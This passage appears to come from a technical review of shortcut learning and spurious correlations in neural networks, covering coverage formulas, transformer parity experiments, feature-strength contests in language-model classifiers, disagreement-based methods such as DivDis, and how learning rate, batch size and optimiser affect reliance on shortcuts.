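The rule is a hypothesis, though it agrees with simulations in the same paper. In those simulations, models relied on the cue and memorised the conflicting examples only when those examples were a small enough share of the data. The models were also more likely to use the cue when it was less noisy than the core feature.

Memorisation may involve only a small part of a network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a few neurons that strongly affected accuracy on conflicting training examples but hardly affected it on aligned ones. Accuracy on conflicting test examples stayed poor.

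A network that has learned the shortcut might still switch to the intended solution later. According to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), this depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. With a weak penalty the network keeps using the shortcut, and with an intermediate one it switches after a delay. The delayed switch resembles *grokking*, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new data long after it has memorised its training data.

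### Images and pretrained networks

Qiu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to tell trucks from cars in images that included a second picture as the cue. The second picture showed a 0 or 1, a 7 or 9, or a dress or coat, in order of increasing difficulty. At p = 0.95, networks trained from random weights did better when the cue was harder, as with the staircases. The training set had only 10,000 images, about 500 of them conflicting at this p, and the core correlation stayed well below 0.9. These runs are therefore better evidence of final performance than of convergence time.

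On Waterbirds, networks with random starting weights never learned to recognise the birds. The intended task is difficult to learn from fewer than 5,000 photographs in any case, so the background didn't necessarily cause this failure.

By contrast, changing the cue or raising p in the vehicle task made little difference to networks pretrained on ImageNet. Refitting only the last layer gave high accuracy on the core feature from the beginning. Pretraining had already taught the network to represent vehicles, so the shortcut could no longer delay learning that feature. Lim and colleagues' Waterbirds results showed that pretraining doesn't protect against every cue.

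Pretraining can also help when it doesn't use class labels. Chiang trained the first layer of the linear networks to predict the cue from the symbol, then trained the whole network on the class. With two layers, 500 symbols and p = 0.96, the second stage took 857 iterations, compared with 1,953 without pretraining. At p = 0.5, pretraining made almost no difference (407 iterations with it and 392 without). For symbols near the ends of the list, predicting the cue amounts to predicting the class. The pretrained network could therefore classify these symbols without the cue, which presumably made it less likely to give the cue a large weight.

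### Cues that appear in only some examples

All of these datasets have complete coverage. Yang and colleagues varied coverage using both artificial patterns and natural cues, such as dim lighting or a grassy setting. Adding 100 images with a natural cue, less than 0.2% of the training data, was enough for networks to learn the association in every case tested. With dim lighting, 10 images had an effect in two of the three classes, while 20 were needed for an effect with bicycles on grass.

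These experiments measured whether the network learned the cue, and didn't measure any delay in learning the intended task. The delay is probably tiny at such low coverage, because examples without the cue still produce their full gradient. If k is the coverage and r is the share of cue-bearing examples in which the cue is right, the calculation behind 4p(1 − p) becomes

remaining signal = (1 − k) + k × 4r(1 − r)

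relative to training without a shortcut. This assumes two balanced classes and that the absence of the cue carries no information about the class.

A cue that is right 99% of the time leaves 4% of the signal for learning the intended task if every example contains the cue, and 52% if half of them do. A cue that appears in 0.2% of examples leaves at least 99.8%, even if it is always right. By this estimate, a network can easily learn a rare shortcut and still learn the intended task almost as fast as it would without the shortcut.

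### When a stronger correlation helps

The main evidence against a simple link between high p and slow learning comes from Chou and Hoang's *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026). They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify the sum of five integers between 0 and 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even.

Each network was trained for 15,000 epochs on 16,384 examples. A run counted as successful if the network ever classified all 2,048 test examples correctly, all of which were conflicting examples. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded. An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that selects which positions in the input to read.

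| Network | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The one-layer networks usually got stuck on the shortcut at high p, as the earlier results suggest. The two-layer networks did better as p increased. At p = 0.9, they also followed the shortcut at first. Those that succeeded started to improve on conflicting examples between a few hundred and more than 10,000 epochs later. With two heads, no run at p = 0.5 succeeded within the 15,000 epochs, so the correlation sped up learning by an unknown factor.

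Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut helps by fitting the aligned examples quickly, after which the conflicting examples dominate the gradient. In their network with two layers and two heads, the average gradient at p = 0.9 was about 17 times as large on conflicting examples as on aligned ones. But any model that uses only the cue would produce a ratio of 9 at this p, and its total signal for the core feature would still be weaker than at p = 0.5. The optimiser, AdamW, partly compensates for small gradients, but the ratio alone doesn't explain why learning was faster.

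The shortcut may instead have taught the networks part of the intended task. To use it, a network has to learn which integers are even, and it needs the same knowledge to work out whether the sum is even. With uncorrelated data, knowing this about one integer doesn't help until the network can combine all five. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. They scored how well the heads' outputs separated odd from even integers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. When the heads were attending most strongly to large integers, the score averaged 0.80 at p = 0.9 and 0.29 at p = 0.5.

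Further support comes from a related task in which the label was the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the cue was the remainder of the first integer. At p = 0.33, the cue and the label are uncorrelated. The network with two layers and two heads succeeded in 93% of runs at p = 0.15, none at 0.33 and 90% at 0.5. A cue that is right less often than chance still carries information about the label, so learning remainders still helps the network predict it. In the parity data of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the cue and the core feature use separate inputs, and learning one does little to help the network learn the other. A direct test would be to train the transformers with a shortcut that shares no steps with the sum.

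The benefit also depends on the task's difficulty and the amount of data. The 16,384 training examples covered about 0.5% of the 3.2 million possible sequences. When Chou and Hoang limited the integers to 0–10, the same number of examples covered about 10% of the possibilities, and the network with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs at every value of p. Extra layers didn't always help. When the task was to find the remainder of the sum and the cue was the remainder of the largest integer, a network with one layer and one head succeeded in 50% of runs at p = 0.5, more often than any two-layer network at any p.

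Many of the successes were also temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head network reached a perfect score on the original task at p = 0.9, but 15 of those later went back to relying mostly on the shortcut.

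## When no training example contradicts the shortcut

At p = 1, the cue gives the right answer on every training example. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain doctors use to treat it. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, a model could fit all the labels using either the drain or the lung.

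The labels fit the intended rule and the shortcut equally well, and both rules score equally well on a held-out split with the same correlation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can produce many different models with equally good scores on data like the training data. Developers who look only at those scores have no grounds for preferring one model to another.

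### Why more training gives no reason to switch

With no conflicting examples, the signal left for the core feature once the network has fully learned the cue, 2p(1 − p), is zero.

We can see the result in the simplified network of Fazla and Hashemi, where the core feature has strength β_c and the cue has strength β_s. At p = 1, both features push every training score in the right direction, and their contributions stay in the ratio β_c : β_s throughout training. On a conflicting test example the contributions have opposite signs, so

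correct label's score on a conflicting example = (β_c − β_s)/(β_c + β_s) × its score on training examples

Suppose the cue is 1.5 times as strong as the core feature. When the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct label on training examples, it assigns 0.36 to the correct label on an example where the cue and the core feature conflict. With more training, the first probability rises to 0.9999 and the second falls to 0.14, so the model becomes more confident in its wrong answer on the conflicting example.

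In a real network, feature strengths can change during training, so a late switch to the core feature is possible, but the labels provide no training signal for it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-neuron formula, the time the core feature needs to catch up grows without limit as p approaches 1. When no example contradicts the shortcut, the delay in learning the intended task therefore never ends unless the model and training method happen to favour the core feature.

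### Same data, different rules

Grammar provides a natural example of p = 1. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front turns "The bird has left" into the same question. The two rules give different results only on sentences such as "The bird that can sing has left", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the correct one to move is "has".

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 transformers trained on sentences where moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one gave the same question. All were perfect on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the two rules gave different questions, one cluster of models moved the first auxiliary and another moved the main one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the random seed alone can decide which cluster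 a model ends up in. An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. If half the runs learn the intended rule and score 100% on a balanced two-class test, while the other half learn the shortcut and score 50%, the mean accuracy is 75%, even though no individual run has that accuracy.

Earlier training on data that separates the rules might help determine which one a model learns. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. In "Dogs play", the verb agrees with both the subject and the nearest noun, but in "Dogs on the donkey play" it agrees only with the subject. They trained small language models on a first language, then on English text from which they had removed sentences of the second kind.

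Including such sentences in the first language had little effect. On the main English test, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.5% when the first language was German, and from 51.2% to 51.8% when it was Japanese, which has few sentences of this kind. Even with English in both stages, accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%. The benefit disappeared when the two stages used separate vocabularies, so the models had not learned a general rule they could apply to any new language.

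### Contests between text features

The outcome is more predictable when one feature is much easier for a model to use than the other. In 2026, a researcher who used AI agents for most of the work ran many experiments that pitted features of text against each other. In one, the training data contained Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other, so a classifier could separate the classes either by language or by whether the text was code or prose. When the trained classifier was given Spanish prose and English code, it labeled them by language.

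The experiments covered 37 features with two values each, such as formal or casual style, true or false claims, and the presence or absence of a planted word. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could form a grid with all four combinations of values. The researcher trained on each diagonal of each grid in turn and tested on the two remaining combinations, which made 1,326 contests. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics.

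The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One method fine-tuned the whole model to output a class label. Another left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The main probe used the average activation over the passage.

The result of a contest was a margin in log-odds, averaged over the two test combinations. It was positive if the classifier followed feature A and negative if it followed feature B. The researcher then gave each feature one number, its *feature strength*, chosen so that

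margin ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Chess ratings work in much the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of their game. To test the ratings, the researcher left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe on the average activation |
|---|---|---|
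| Fit to held-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with four other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |

These predictions are for new pairings of features that had already appeared in many other contests. Estimating the strength of an entirely new feature would require contests that include it, or some other method.

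For probes, the size of a feature's effect on the activations provides such an estimate. Let u be the change in average activation that feature A causes, and v the change that feature B causes. If the effects simply add up, a probe trained on A and B together points in the direction u + v. A test passage with A but without B differs from the midpoint in the direction u − v, and its score is proportional to

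(u + v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. A single number per feature works so well because each feature contributes one squared length. The strength condition predicts the same behavior at p = 1, since a feature's kernel strength in a linear model is its squared size.

Fine-tuning fitted this account less well. Its strength ranking correlated with the probe's at only 0.63, and it responded more to marks such as planted strings than expected from their effect on the activations.

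### Weak features, reversals and ties

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between lying and first-person voice, the fine-tuned classifier relied on voice, even for an impersonal passage in which every sentence was false. Someone who trains a lie detector on data with a perfect spurious correlation is therefore likely to get a classifier that detects something other than lying. All the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning in a 27-billion-parameter model, but only harmfulness became much stronger.

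Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, moved the fine-tuned classifier's margin towards that feature by 3.7 on average. This changed the winner in 58% of near-ties, but not where one feature was clearly stronger. The probe's margin moved by 0.22, and the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

The direction of the correlation also sometimes affected which feature the model learned, which a single strength per feature can't explain. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was flipped. A similar reversal occurred with sycophancy and hedging. These cases usually involved features with related activations, but other related pairs did not reverse, and the researcher found no conclusive explanation. Almost all the reversals occurred with fine-tuning.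 Under the calculation for probes, reversals can't happen, because flipping the correlation swaps u + v and u − v and leaves their product unchanged.

When two features were similarly strong, the model gave the same label to nearly every input and used neither feature in about 40% of fine-tuning runs. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, much as changing the random seed did in the grammar experiments.

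The researcher was about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The main worry was the generated passages, which the researcher had only spot-checked. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, though an automated reviewer and spot checks reproduced the main numbers. The similar rankings across models make a chance result unlikely, but they would not rule out a flaw in the passages, which all the models shared.

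These experiments measure which feature the classifier ends up using, not how quickly it learns either one. The classifier may well learn a strong feature early, but feature strength does not measure convergence time.

### Naming the intended feature

An instruction can supply information that the labels lack. In another set of runs, the prompt included an instruction to use one of the two features and ignore everything else, for instance to classify a passage only by how many specific figures it contained. The control was a neutral prompt of the same form.

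With fine-tuning, naming a feature in the instruction moved the classifier towards it in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which the classifier had favoured the competing feature. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because it already relied on them heavily. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying. One plausible reason naming works is that the instruction already leads the model to answer partly by the named feature, so training can reduce the loss by strengthening that tendency.

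Naming the intended feature in the instruction hardly affected the probe, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed its representation of the passage, which is the probe's only input. Fine-tuning with an explicit prompt is therefore a better choice than training a probe for a developer who knows the intended feature but cannot break the correlation.

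### What language models learn first

Other experiments provide evidence on the order of learning, but in most of them the shortcut did not correlate perfectly with the label. Du, Yan and colleagues (*Less Learn Shortcut*, 2022) studied a Chinese dataset of 238,766 question pairs, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. They called a word *biased* if it occurred in at least three examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. The word for "handy", for example, appeared in 35 examples, 33 of them with the same label. About 41% of the training examples contained at least one biased word.

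Du and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with the training examples in different orders. When examples with biased words came first, the loss fell faster than in random order, then rose slightly when the other examples began. When the examples with biased words came last, the loss fell more slowly at first, then faster once the model reached them.

So these examples were easier to learn, but the words may not be the only reason. The definition also includes many words that match a label by coincidence. With two equally common labels, a word that appears in three examples has a 25% chance of getting the same label every time. An analysis of individual predictions gives better evidence that the models used the words, because biased words contributed more than randomly chosen words.

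*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracked a planted cue during fine-tuning, using a marker related to the label in 80% of the training examples (the cue coverage). If the marker always matched the label, no example contradicted it. The marker's share of the model's *attribution*, a score of how much each word contributes to a prediction, peaked early in training, at about the time attributions stopped changing much. Accuracy on validation examples without markers stayed high throughout. The unmarked 20% of training examples makes this less surprising, because those examples still required the intended task and, by the earlier coverage formula, preserved a fifth of the original signal for learning it.

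Language models learn tasks in a fairly consistent order during pretraining. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models reached fixed accuracies on a range of tasks. The order had an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and models usually learned individual skills before tasks that combined them. If a cue is one step of the intended task, models should therefore tend to learn the cue first, as happened with the parity of one integer in Chou and Hoang's sums.

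*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a small transformer separated broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones. In the paper's simplified theory, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. This strength plays a role much like that of the eigenvalues in Lim and colleagues' analysis.

Fine-tuning starts from whatever pretraining has made easy to use. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning barely affected how the lower half of a model's layers handled changes in wording and meaning. Errors caused by shared words remained common even in the upper layers. This may be why the strength rankings were so similar across models, which had all been pretrained on large collections of text.

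### Training several predictors to disagree

The most direct cure for p = 1 is to add labelled conflicting examples. If a developer has only unlabelled ones, another option is to train several predictors that fit the labelled data in different ways and choose between them afterwards. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Its loss is

classification loss on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on unlabelled data + λ₂ × penalty for unexpected class proportions

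*Mutual information* measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answer on the unlabelled data. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

The unlabelled data must break the correlation. Suppose one head follows the cue and the other follows the core feature. In a balanced two-class set with q = 0.5, their predictions are independent and the mutual information is zero. It rises to 0.08 at q = 0.7, 0.37 at q = 0.9 and its maximum, 0.69, at q = 1. The method therefore penalises the correct pair of heads more as the correlation in the unlabelled data gets stronger. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) trains models that prefer shape and models that prefer texture on each other's predictions, and makes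 a similar assumption about its unlabelled data.

The usual way to then choose a head in DivDis is to label the 16 unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. Labelling random examples is less efficient, because two heads that follow different features disagree on only a fraction 1 − q of them. A person can also choose by inspecting which part of an image each head uses. This requires no new labels, but the person must know what the task is about.

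Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting training images. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained models. Choosing the better of that pair with the same kind of labels gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. But the ordinary models were trained without the unlabelled images, so the comparison doesn't show that DivDis makes better use of the same information. On the original CelebA task, where p is below 1, DivDis scored 55.0%, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it for worst-group accuracy.

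DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, compare predictions on unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) contrasts them with methods that make models respond to different parts of the training inputs. Those methods can work without unlabelled data, but Lee and colleagues' implementation of one scored only 33.4% on the same Waterbirds task. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some common losses for maximising disagreement are inconsistent, meaning that a model can minimise the loss without maximising the disagreement.

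Using several predictors also helps decide which examples to label. A common approach is to label the examples on which a single model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails under spurious correlations, because the model can be confidently wrong on the examples that would correct it. Two heads that follow different features can both be confident on such an example, but their disagreement still shows that it is worth labeling.

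A second predictor may also find a second shortcut. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied a different family of methods, which discourage a model from using one known cue, on data that also contained a hidden cue. In their hardest number task, the model had to decide whether a sum was divisible by 7, 11 or 13. After they discouraged the known cue by reweighting examples, the model's predictions agreed with the hidden cue 99.5% of the time, up from 68.7%, and accuracy without either cue stayed at 50%. Accuracy was still about 50% when they left out the hidden cue. Disagreement training has the same limit, because none of the network's heads will use the core feature if the network can't learn it from the available data.

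## How learning rate, batch size and optimiser change the outcome

When some training examples conflict with the spurious cue, the training settings affect how much a network learns from them. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images showing two digits side by side and raised its accuracy on a balanced test from 42% to 96% by changing only the learning rate.

A network learns every feature faster with a larger learning rate. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-neuron formula, doubling the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the time the core feature needs to catch up with the shortcut at p = 0.95 from 368 steps to 184. Training without the correlation speeds up by the same factor, so the relative delay and the finished network stay the same.

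Changing the learning rate affects only the speed of training as long as the steps are small enough for training to behave like a continuous process. Larger steps can overshoot, and the network may then end up relying on a different feature. One way to check is to plot accuracy on examples where the shortcut and the intended feature conflict against learning rate × number of steps. If the curves for different learning rates coincide, the learning rate has changed only the speed.

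### What happens when only the learning rate changes

Barsbey and colleagues trained several kinds of network on four ten-class image datasets, using a constant learning rate, batches of 100 and no penalty on the weights. Each run continued until training accuracy reached 100%. They tried higher and higher learning rates until a run with any of the random seeds diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy.

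The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy in each sweep. A network that used only the cue would score 10%.

| Dataset | Core feature | Cue | p | Fully connected | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | digit shape | colour | 0.975 | 72.7–76.1% | 68.3–91.5% | 55.7–86.4% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | brighter right digit | 0.975 | 69.3–72.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 42.0–95.7% |
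| MNIST-CIFAR | object in a photograph | digit beside it | 0.9 | 35.2–35.4% (p = 0.75) | 26.2–47.5% | 23.3–34.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object in a photograph | type of image damage | 0.9 | 46.9–51.9% (p = 0.75) | 35.2–47.8% | 36.3–45.5% |

Barsbey and colleagues report that accuracy generally rose with the learning rate across these datasets and networks. On Colored-MNIST, the learning rate mattered much more for the deeper networks. It made almost no difference to the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, but that sweep covered only rates from 0.001 to 0.01, while the ResNet-18 sweep went up to 0.25.

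The networks trained at a low learning rate did not just need more training. Every network had fitted all its training images, including the conflicting ones. When the researchers continued training until the loss fell below 0.00001, balanced accuracy barely changed at either rate. The low-rate networks had probably memorised many of the roughly 1,500 conflicting images in Colored-MNIST.

The learning rate seems to matter most early in training. One test trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and later dropping to 0.001. Keeping the high rate for the first 1,000 steps (two epochs) gave almost the full benefit. On Colored-MNIST, the pattern across learning rates also persisted when the rate was cut tenfold after 1,000 steps.

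The effect was smaller in a more realistic setting. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA with the AdamW optimiser, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without any planted cue, relied less on backgrounds and textures when trained at higher learning rates. This suggests that large learning rates help on ordinary benchmarks partly by reducing reliance on shortcuts that occur naturally in the data.

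### Why large steps can weaken a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Networks tend to learn the cue first at any learning rate, but a large rate also makes their weights and logits grow quickly. A network that relies on the cue and has large logits is confidently wrong on examples where the cue conflicts with the label, so these examples come to dominate the loss.

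Consider a two-class task with p = 0.9 and a model that gives a score of m to whichever label the cue points to. Aligned examples contribute p(1 − σ(m)) to the size of the gradient and conflicting ones contribute (1 − p)σ(m), so

conflicting share of gradient = (1 − p)σ(m) / [(1 − p)σ(m) + p(1 − σ(m))]

| Score m | Conflicting share of gradient | Conflicting share of loss | Net push on the cue's score, p − σ(m) | Signal for the core feature |
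|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | +0.17 | 0.32 |
| log 9 ≈ 2.2 | 50% | 71% | 0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | −0.09 | 0.11 |

With small steps, the score rises to log 9, the cue-only logit, and stays there. A large step can overshoot that value. If the score reaches 5, conflicting examples supply 94% of the gradient and push it back down.

The total signal for the core feature is weaker when the cue's score is 5 than when it is log 9, because the aligned examples have almost stopped contributing. Overshooting can therefore help only through its later effect on the cue. There would be no such benefit if the cue's score were a single adjustable number. As long as the score stayed within bounds, its upward and downward updates would have to balance over time, so σ(m) would average p and the signal for the core feature would average 2p(1 − p), just as it does without overshooting.

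This result changes in a network with several layers, because the cue's score depends on a product of weights. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, each step changes the cue weight in proportion to its current size. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the weight 1% smaller, and swings of 50% leave it 25% smaller. Large swings therefore keep the weight below the level it would reach with small steps, which leaves more signal for the core feature.

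This calculation is simplified, but it fits what Barsbey and colleagues saw inside their networks. In one neuron, reliance on colour built up over several steps until a single large update reset it. They also tracked which units of a ResNet-18 responded mainly to digits and which to colour. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the units that were digit units after about ten steps remained so at the end of training, while colour units often changed.

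Their other evidence is less direct. For each run, they recorded the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples, and this peak correlated strongly with final balanced accuracy. Since the learning rate varied between runs, it could have raised both quantities without one causing the other. They also prove that, as logits grow, the gradient becomes far larger on the part of the network that uses the cue than on the part that uses the core feature. The proof assumes that the core part has already learned a stable rule, so it can explain why the network comes to rely less on the cue but not how it learned the core feature.

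Puli and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, in which large learning rates prevent the network from approaching the max-margin solution and make the margins more uniform. If so, aligned and conflicting examples should have more similar losses at high rates. Barsbey and colleagues found no sign of this on the two datasets they checked. On Double MNIST, the average loss on conflicting examples was about 100 times that on aligned ones at a low rate, and about 135,000 times at a high rate. On Colored-MNIST, the ratio changed little.

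### A study with the opposite result

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), Suhail, Goel and Sethi found that higher learning rates made image classifiers rely more on shortcuts. They added artificial shortcuts to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, then compared accuracy on test images with and without the shortcuts. Vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most and convolutional networks least, with fully connected networks in between.

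The ranking of the last two agrees with Barsbey and colleagues' results on Colored-MNIST, where a plain convolutional network scored between 88.2% and 91.5% across the sweep and a fully connected one never passed 76.1%. The effect of the learning rate differs from theirs, possibly because the number of conflicting examples differs. If an artificial mark matches the label in every training image, a confident model makes no mistakes that could move it away from the shortcut, however large its logits become. A larger learning rate then only strengthens the easiest feature sooner. Some of the measured drop in accuracy may also occur because images without the mark look unfamiliar to the model.

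A direct test would be to repeat the same learning-rate sweep at p = 0.9, 0.99 and 1. If the explanation based on confident mistakes is right, the benefit of a large rate should shrink as conflicting examples become rarer and disappear at p = 1, where there are none. Until someone runs that test, the case for large learning rates is good when a few per cent of training examples conflict with the cue, but weak when none do.

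### Batch size and other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time for a ResNet-18. *Focal loss* gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, used here in an adaptive version, searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The ranges again show the lowest and highest balanced accuracy.

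| Setting varied | Colored-MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size, from 100 down to 3 | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum, from 0.1 to 0.99 | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 85.0–95.9% | 25.9–40.4% |
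| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 96.7–97.8% | 46.9–48.3% |

If only balanced accuracy matters, the learning rate has no special advantage. On Double MNIST, the best batch size and the best L2 penalty both did slightly better than the best learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues prefer a high learning rate mainly because it also made the networks easier to compress. Sharpness-aware minimisation worked on the two digit datasets, but its best result on MNIST-CIFAR was 13 points below that of the best learning rate, so it is less dependable.

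Learning rate, momentum and batch size may affect the outcome partly in the same way, by changing the size of the steps. *Momentum* adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. If the gradient stays the same, a momentum of 0.99 eventually makes each step 100 times as large as it would be without momentum, while a momentum of 0.1 makes it only 1.1 times as large.

Small batches make updates more uneven. Suppose p = 0.975 and a network follows the cue so confidently that aligned examples produce almost no gradient. Averaged over the whole dataset, the conflicting examples contribute a slope of about 0.025 at every step. With batches of three, about 93% of steps contain no conflicting example and barely change the network. Most of the others contain exactly one, which contributes a slope of about 0.33, or 13 times the average. The total push is the same, but it comes in rare, large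 updates, much like the ones that reset colour use in single neurons.

### Small batches as a game between features

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using evolutionary game theory. In their model, each training example is a player that trains either the part of the network that uses the core feature or the part that uses the cue. The player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The strategy with the higher average payoff spreads, and players occasionally switch strategies at random.

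The payoffs depend on how far training has already strengthened each part. If the network has learned some of the cue and none of the core feature, one choice of the model's parameters gives these values:

| | Update favours the core part | Update favours the cue part |
|---|---|---|
| Example trains the core part | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Example trains the cue part | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Every example does best if all of them train the core part, since 1.1 is more than 0.8. But in full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset, an example does better by training the core part only once about 66% of the examples already do. Li and colleagues prove that full-batch training therefore ends with every example training the cue part (Theorem 11).

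With small random batches, a batch may by chance consist almost entirely of examples that train the core part. Each of these examples then has a payoff of nearly 1.1, compared with about 0.8 for the rest, so training the core part becomes more common. Under this rule, the whole population eventually trains the core part (Theorem 12).

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Li and colleagues use squared error and assume that separate parts of the network have already formed for the two features. They also assume that examples switch strategies according to payoff, instead of deriving this from gradient descent. The results describe the limit of infinite time and very rare random switching. With these payoffs and batches of 128, more than 100 examples in the same batch would have to be training the core part, and waiting for that could take far longer than any real training run. Li and colleagues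 add that if a network learns a great deal about the shortcut early on, this may be very difficult to reverse.

In one experiment, a fully connected network learned two-class Colored-MNIST with colour matching the digit class in 90% of images (p = 0.9). Full-batch training and batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy. After training, the gradients of individual images grouped by colour in the full-batch network and by digit class in the small-batch network. Test accuracy was 97.10% for the full-batch network and 98.06% for the small-batch network, but the test set had the same correlation as the training data. If both networks classified every image with a matching colour correctly, their accuracies on images with a conflicting colour were about 71% and 81%. The one-point difference in test accuracy may therefore correspond to a ten-point difference on the images that show whether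 a network relies on colour.

Training on mini-batches doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains on random batches and still follows the shortcut, but their theorem requires large batches, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from small ones. The evidence from images supports using smaller batches, though the best size will depend on the learning rate.

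### Noise in the inputs has the opposite effect

Randomness in batch selection seems to help networks learn the core feature, but adding random noise to the images can hinder this. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the pixels of Colored-MNIST, networks relied more on colour, although the noise contained no information about colour or class.

Part of the explanation is that noise hides the weaker feature first. In their data, colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation between images and digit class for 16.6%. They analyse a simplified model in which each feature has a strength β in the matrix of similarities between images, and the noise has a level s. If β is no greater than s, the feature is lost in the noise. If β is larger, the match between the feature and what can still be recovered from the data is

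match = 1 − s²/β²

where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the strengths of colour and digit class have the same ratio as their shares of the variation. Noise just strong enough to hide digit class completely would then leave colour with a match of 0.57.

The network can also use noise to memorise the conflicting images, as in the simulations by Bayat and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' equations for the strength of each part, more data noise makes learning fade sooner, before the core part has overtaken the cue part. At one level of batch randomness, the core part overtook the cue part when data noise was low but stayed behind when data noise was high. Adding pixel noise to reduce overfitting could therefore strengthen a colour shortcut, though noise that obscured the colours might not.

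### Adam and stochastic gradient descent

The mini-batch method described so far is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most practitioners use an alternative, most commonly *Adam*, which divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. A weight with a consistently small gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In its simplest form, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

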